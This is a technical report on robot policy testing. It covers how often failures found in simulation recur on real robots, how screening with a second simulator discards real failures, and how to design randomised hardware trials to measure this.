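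The gap between simulation and hardware is less likely to be due to chance. If the real failure rate were 4.4%, the chance of five or more failures in 20 trials would be well under 1%. Even if every simulated failure was real, most of the car's real failures must have come from situations that it handled in simulation, so a search in simulation would have missed them. The same thing happened with robot arms in *SO-101 Bench* (2026), where 57 paired episodes succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot, while only 10 failed in simulation and succeeded on the robot.

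### How choosing the cases changes the rate

In each of these experiments, the researchers who ran the search also decided which cases to try.

| Experiment | Found by the search | Tried on hardware | Rule for choosing | Checks passed beforehand | Failed on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover with image noise | 600 patterns | 60 patterns, once each | Fixed rule, half from each side of the screen | Two runs in one simulator, which half had failed to pass | 95% of simulated failures, 47% of simulated passes |
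| Car and pedestrian | About 26 unsafe tests | 2 tests, 8 runs | By eye, leaving out cases that were hard to stage | None | Both tests, 5 of 8 runs |
| Printed objects | Shapes for a plug and 22 other objects | 4 shapes, 120 trials | None given | Many starting positions in the same simulator | All 4 shapes, 76 of 120 trials |
| Walking robot | One learned attack | One attack at two strengths, number of trials not given | Full strength, then weaker | None | At full strength only |
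| Model car | Number not given | 1 predicted failure | The worst one | None | 1 of 1 |

None of these cases had to recur in a second physics engine or with different friction, so the rates don't measure the effect of such screening. They could even be higher than the rate for screened candidates from an ordinary search, depending on how the researchers chose the cases.

Choosing the most severe simulated failures tends to raise the share that reproduce on hardware, if the simulator is roughly right. If a simulated car passes 1.9 metres from a pedestrian, the real car can pass half a metre farther away and still be unsafe, whereas a simulated pass at 2.45 metres leaves no room for an error that large. In the rover experiment, patterns that made the simulated rover leave the track sooner also tended to make the real rover leave it sooner, with a correlation of 0.62. Testing severe cases first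 is reasonable, but the resulting rate applies to those cases, and engineers should expect a smaller share of milder failures to reproduce. Severity can also mislead when the simulator is badly wrong, because an error that throws a can out of a basket at 22 metres per second would rank among the most severe failures.

Choosing cases after seeing the robot's results inflates the rate much more. Suppose only 20% of a team's candidates are real. If the team tries ten, there is an 89% chance that at least one will work. If it then publishes a video of only that one, readers will see one success in one attempt. Reporting only the highest failure rate has a similar effect. If ten candidates each fail in half of all robot trials and the team tries each of them ten times, the highest observed failure rate will be about 74% on average. There is no sign that any of these teams hid unsuccessful trials.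 Still, Goel and colleagues emphasise a fall in the success rate to 22.5%, which is the larger of the two falls measured for the plug. The average success rate for the two altered plugs was 39%.

Evidence from industry sometimes consists only of engineers' opinions. For *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues worked with ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal. Their search produced 429 obstacle courses, and an experimental navigation program failed on about 60% of them in simulation. Eight ANYbotics engineers answered a survey after the company had used the method for six months. One wrote that every real failure they had seen had already turned up in the simulated tests, and 71% of those who answered the question found the method very valuable for deciding which physical tests to run first.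 Khatiri and colleagues don't report how many simulated failures anyone tried to repeat on a robot. Engineers who only compare real failures with earlier simulated ones have no occasion to notice simulated failures that would never happen on a robot. Other searches stop at simulation. Kim, for example, writes that the failure boundaries found in Isaac Sim still need testing on real robots.

### An experiment that would measure the gain

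Engineers could measure both the gain and the loss by trying kept and rejected candidates drawn at random. The experiment could go like this:

1. Before any robot trials, the team fixes the policy, the screen's pass rule and the definition of a real failure. It also decides when an operator may stop a run early and how to score such a run.
2. The team runs the search and keeps one candidate from each group of near-copies, so that a single engine fault can't dominate the results.
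3. It puts every remaining candidate through the screen, then draws some at random from those the screen kept and some from those it rejected.
4. A colleague shuffles the two sets together, adds some ordinary scenes, and gives the operator only the layouts. Someone who hasn't seen the screen's results judges the videos.
5. The operator runs the scenes in the shuffled order, so that a worn gripper or a weak battery affects both groups equally.

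The ordinary scenes show the policy's baseline failure rate, as the trials without a mirror did for Liu and colleagues. Without blinding, small choices, such as exactly where to put the mug or whether a wobbly grasp counts as a drop, could bias the results in favour of the screen.

Suppose the screen keeps K candidates and rejects R, and that shares p and q of the two groups fail on the robot. Then

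reproduction rate without the screen = (K p + R q) / (K + R)

share of real failures discarded = R q / (K p + R q)

The gain is p divided by the first of these. As in the rover experiment, the weighting by K and R is necessary because the team chooses how many candidates to try from each group.

In the earlier example with 200 candidates, two checks keep 62, of which 83% are real, and reject 138, of which 21% are real. If the team tries 20 from each group on the robot, it should see about 17 failures among the kept and 4 among the rejected. A difference this large would almost never occur by chance, so these 40 trials are enough to show that this screen works.

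Estimating the share of real failures that the screen discards takes more trials. Four failures in 20 trials of rejected candidates are consistent with 8% to 42% of all rejected candidates being real failures. Even if the team knew the exact rate among kept candidates, the screen could be discarding 18% to 53% of the real failures. Ten failures in 50 trials would narrow that last range to 23% to 47%. A team that mainly worries about missed failures should therefore use most of its trials on rejected candidates.

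One trial per candidate is usually best for estimating the average, because testing a new candidate adds more information than repeating a trial. Repeats help establish whether a particular candidate is real. The team should also save the result of every simulated check, not just the final decision. It can then use the same robot trials to estimate how a different pass rule would have performed, or whether the second engine added anything to the friction test, as long as it accounts for how it sampled the candidates.

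Some candidates will be too dangerous to try, such as those in which a robot might fall down a staircase. The team should remove these from both groups before the draw, so the results will apply only to failures that are safe to stage. If operators instead skipped dangerous scenes as they came up, they would probably skip more of the candidates the screen kept, because those are more likely to be real. This would make the screen look worse than it is.

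## Paired trials: real failures that a screen would discard

Several studies have run the same episodes in a simulator and on a robot. They used ordinary tasks rather than searching for failures, but they show how often the robot fails in an episode that succeeds in simulation. An engineer who used such a simulator to confirm candidate failures would wrongly discard these real ones.

The loss could be smaller for failures found by a search, because a situation that makes a policy fail in one simulator is probably more likely to make it fail in another. It could also be larger, because a search tends to find unusual contacts, where simulators differ most.

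### Five policies on a low-cost arm

Truman Hickok, who built *SO-101 Bench*, tested five policies on a 3D-printed arm and in a digital twin of the set-up. Four were vision-language-action models fine-tuned only on demonstrations recorded in the twin. The fifth was an agent that used a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to write the control code and one of the other four policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects. Each policy attempted 45 layouts once in the twin and once on the arm. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. Hickok overlaid the outlines of the simulated objects on the overhead camera's view so that the real objects started in matching positions.

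The twin and the arm gave the same result in 56% to 91% of episodes, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the policy succeeded in the twin but failed on the arm. The rest of the breakdown follows from the published counts. For example, the agent succeeded 38 times in the twin and 29 times on the arm, and its results differed on 11 layouts, so it must have failed only on the arm in 10 of them and only in the twin in one.

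| Policy | Failures on the arm | Of these, successes in the twin | Failures in the twin | Of these, failures on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 16 | 10 (63%) | 7 | 6 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 21 | 11 (52%) | 15 | 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 34 | 17 (50%) | 20 | 17 |
| π0.5 | 37 | 15 (41%) | 23 | 22 |
| MolmoAct2 | 38 | 4 (11%) | 34 | 34 |
| All | 146 | 57 (39%) | 99 | 89 (90%) |

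Used as a screen, the twin would have discarded 39% of the real failures. It would also have raised the reproduction rate from 65% to 90%, and a laboratory that tried only the failures it kept would have seen the higher rate but not the real failures it lost. In the odds formula, 61% of real failures and 13% of the episodes that succeeded on the arm passed this check. The ratio is 4.8, much better than the 2.7 in the example with 200 candidates, but the check loses about twice as many real failures.

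The screen would have discarded the largest share of real failures for the best policies. MolmoAct2 failed in most episodes wherever it ran, so the twin's errors rarely changed the result. A good policy's failures depend more on details that a simulator can get wrong. For the agent and Galaxea 0.5 together, the twin would have discarded 21 of 37 real failures, or 57%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a screen becomes less reliable as policies improve. The five policies ranked in the same order in the twin as on the arm, so a simulator can rank policies correctly and still miss many individual failures.

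Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because each layout ran only once in the twin and once on hardware. But chance alone would produce about as many disagreements in one direction as in the other, so most of the 57 must have occurred because the twin was easier.

Hickok's main explanation is the bin, which was far lighter in reality than in simulation. An episode counts as a failure if the bin moves more than half an inch, and five of the agent's 16 real failures happened because it knocked the bin. However, the policies succeeded 47 more times in the twin than on the arm, and the bin tasks account for only 24 of those extra successes, so weighing the bin would have removed at most about half of the gap.

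Hickok also scaled many of the larger objects in the twin to between 0.7 and 0.9 of their real size, which probably made them easier to grip and to fit into tight spaces. The policies may also have done better in the twin because they had trained there and not in the room with the real arm.

Some simulators are harder than reality. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the π0 policy stacked dishes in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones, and put a marker away in 48% of real trials but only 4% of simulated ones. A screen built on that simulator would discard few real failures but send many false ones to the robot.

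A robot may also fail in different ways in simulation and on hardware. Hickok trained one GR00T policy on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested the first on hardware and the second in simulation on matching tasks. In 144 episodes where both failed and the task involved placing or moving an object, the type of failure (wrong object, bad grasp or bad placement) matched in only 47%. The policies and the exact object positions differed, so identical policies would probably match more often. But if a simulated failure must have the same cause as the real one to count as reproducing it, screening with the twin would have discarded more than 39% of the real failures.

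### Knocking things over

A simulator can predict how often a robot fails at a task but miss the accidents the robot causes while doing it. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored safety separately from success. In its Clutter task, a robot arm must take an object from among tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the version of its Cabinet task used here, the arm must open a drawer and clear its path under a similar rule.

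They tested three policies in one scene per task, in simulation and on a physical arm. Each policy ran 30 times under the usual conditions and 30 times with the target object's appearance changed or the objects moved. Each row of the table covers 90 simulated and 90 real runs.

| Task and conditions | Failed the task, simulation | Failed the task, robot | Broke the safety rule, simulation | Broke the safety rule, robot |
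|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, usual | 33 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 49 | 41 | 0 | 53 |
| Cabinet, usual | 67 | 65 | 27 | 29 |
| Cabinet, changed | 80 | 80 | 19 | 37 |

Across the 12 combinations of policy, task and conditions, success rates in simulation were strongly correlated with those on the real robot (0.91), but rates of safety rule violations were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

Nobody paired these runs one by one, so the exact share of Cabinet failures that a screen would lose is unknown. But in some combinations the robot broke the rule more often than the simulated arm did, so at least 32 of the 66 real Cabinet violations have no simulated counterpart however the runs are paired. In Clutter, the simulated arm never broke the rule, so a screen would have discarded all 57 real violations. More simulated runs would have helped little, because in the full benchmark seven policies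 made 5,775 simulated Clutter runs without a violation.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Software judged the simulated runs and an operator judged the real ones, so the operator may have counted small knocks that the software ignored. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. Still, stricter scoring alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 0 and 53 in 90 runs. The mug that falls off the shelf is an accident of this kind, so an engineer who wants to screen for it should check that the second simulator reproduces known drops as well as known success rates.

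### An early comparison with a model car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made an early comparison of this kind in *Mind the Gap!*, using a small electric car called the Donkey Car. The simulated and real cars steered alike but took different paths. Biagiola and colleagues later used the Donkey Car's digital twin to check their digital siblings.

They then corrupted the camera images in 95 ways, including noise, blur and weather effects, and had three driving networks attempt one lap under each. Of the 285 laps, 76 went worse on the real track and 44 went worse in the twin. The simulated car completed 86 of its laps without leaving the track, and the real car failed under the same conditions in 25 of those. The real car failed about 206 times, so screening in the twin would have discarded roughly 12% of the real failures. The corrupted images made the networks fail most of the time in both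 places, and frequent failure probably explains the small loss here, as it does for MolmoAct2. Stocco and colleagues also trained each network separately for the twin and the real car, so the difference isn't entirely due to the simulator.

With adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network, the real car instead did better than the simulated one in 16 of 36 conditions and never did worse. The same simulator can therefore understate one type of failure and overstate another.

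### Which real failures are most at risk

**Soft or deformable contact.** A sponge may slip out of a gripper because it folds. If the second engine treats the sponge as rigid, the grip may hold, and the screen will then discard the failure. Hickok's twin contains only rigid objects, so it could not show a failure like this. Simulators that model softness can be useful. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports a correlation of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success rates. Researchers have measured the errors that engines make with foam and cloth, but the claim that these errors would cause a screen to discard real policy failures is an inference.

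**A narrow range of physical values.** In Hickok's measured example, the robot knocked the bin out of place only when it was light. Varying the simulated bin's weight by 20% would still have excluded the real weight. A very wide range would have included it, but the failure would have appeared in only a small share of runs, as with the mug that slips only at certain friction values. Changing a contact setting can also hide or create a failure for no physical reason, as in the replays by Zhou and colleagues.

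**Failures that occur in few runs.** On the Cabinet task under the usual conditions, π0.5 broke the safety rule in 4 of 30 real runs and 6 of 30 simulated ones. The simulated rate was close to the real one, but a rule that requires three failures in five reruns would keep a failure with that simulated rate only 6% of the time, a figure calculated from the measured rate. The pass rule alone causes this loss, so a better simulator would not prevent it.

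Some failures depend on a particular visual effect. When Stocco and colleagues changed the contrast, brightness or saturation of the images, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps and the real car completed 7. The mirror experiments measured a similar loss within simulation. None of these experiments tested the same trained policy on a real robot in the same scenes with and without the effect, so we can only infer how many real failures a screen would discard in practice.

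The hardest failures to notice are those that every simulator misses because it makes the task too easy, since adding another simulator doesn't recover them. The Clutter violations are the clearest candidate, though only one simulator was measured to miss them, and it is an inference that others would too.

This problem may be worse in learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict the camera images that a robot's movements will produce. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the movements in successful recordings of a robot picking up a cup, then ran the altered movements on the robot to see which ones failed. They gave the failed movements to a learned simulator adapted to the robot. Its predictions looked more like success than failure for 13 of 15 real failures in one evaluation and 15 of 15 in another.

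Training on verified failures reduced this to between 4 and 6 of 15. In a larger test, with true outcomes from a conventional simulator, the same method raised the share of failures that the model predicted correctly from 20% to 70%, but it also raised the share of successes that the model wrongly predicted as failures from 31% to 38%. Before the extra training, the model was more likely to predict failure for a success than for a failure, so a screen based on it would have lowered the reproduction rate.

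Simulated robots are also usually in perfect condition. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 18 simulated tasks with a hidden hardware fault, such as a moved camera, a miscalibrated arm or worn gripper pads. A screen could add faults like these to its reruns, so that a drop that happens only with worn pads might recur.

### What the remedies cost in robot trials

Ranking candidates instead of rejecting them requires no extra trials, and Stocco and colleagues measured how well it can work. For the 86 conditions that the simulated car had handled, they estimated the driving network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly on each image, with random parts of the network switched off, and recording how much the steering varied. The 42 conditions with high uncertainty contained 21 of the 25 real failures. Finding as many by trying the conditions in random order would have taken about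 72 trials.

The score used to rank runs matters. Biagiola and colleagues predicted failures in another simulator better when they used the car's distance from the centre of its lane, but that distance didn't help Stocco and colleagues choose real trials. Runs also can't be ranked if their scores are all the same. Every simulated Clutter run had zero violations, so an engineer would have to rank them by a finer measure, such as how far the nearest cup tilted.

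A k-of-n rule requires more trials because it keeps more candidates. In the example with 200 candidates, if the checks are independent, the three-of-four rule needs about 14 more robot trials than two compulsory checks and finds about 14 more real failures.

Hickok's results show how much that assumption matters. Suppose an engineer ran each layout three times in the twin and kept it if the policy failed at least once. If every real failure had the same 61% chance of appearing in each run, the screen would keep 94% of them. It would recover about 48 of the 57 lost failures and add about 64 robot trials, 16 of them wasted. But if the twin always made the same 57 episodes too easy, the extra runs would recover none and could still add 16 wasted trials. The reruns take no robot time, so it is worth finding out which case is closer to the truth.

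Choosing the simulator to suit the failure looks sensible, because no simulator is best at everything. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* gives the correlation between each simulated benchmark's ranking of five policies and the ranking on a real robot:

| What changed | VLA-Arena (MuJoCo) | SIMPLER | REALM (Isaac Sim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
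| Object positions | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | – | 0.7 |

An engineer might therefore use VLA-Arena to check a failure that involves a reworded instruction, but not one that involves lighting. But the evidence for any one choice is thin. With only five policies, a correlation of 0.7 or more would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The benchmarks also differ in their images and objects, not just their engines, and Hickok's twin missed failures even though its rankings were good.

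Producing these figures took 1,115 real runs, far more than most laboratories can do. An easier test is to take ten failures of the relevant type that have already happened on the robot and rerun them in the simulator. If all ten recur, the engineer can be 95% confident that the simulator reproduces at least 74% of such failures. This test needs no new trials if the laboratory has kept good records of its failures, including the position of every object.

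None of these methods can find a real failure in a candidate that looks completely safe in simulation. To find those failures, the engineer has to test some randomly chosen rejected candidates on hardware, using one trial for each. Hickok's policies failed on the arm in 45% of the episodes that had gone well in the twin, and the small rover failed in a similar share of the cases that had passed in its simulator. The Donkey Car failed in 29% of such cases. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), where an AI agent practised tasks in simulation before trying them on a robot, two of ten failed. If rejected candidates behaved like these episodes, the engineer would find a real failure every two to five trials.

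A screen that discards many real failures is therefore easy to detect. If 45% of the rejected candidates are real failures, five trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same chance takes 14 trials if 20% are real, 59 if 5% are real, and 299 if 1% are real. That last number is more than the 138 candidates that two checks reject in the example with 200 candidates.
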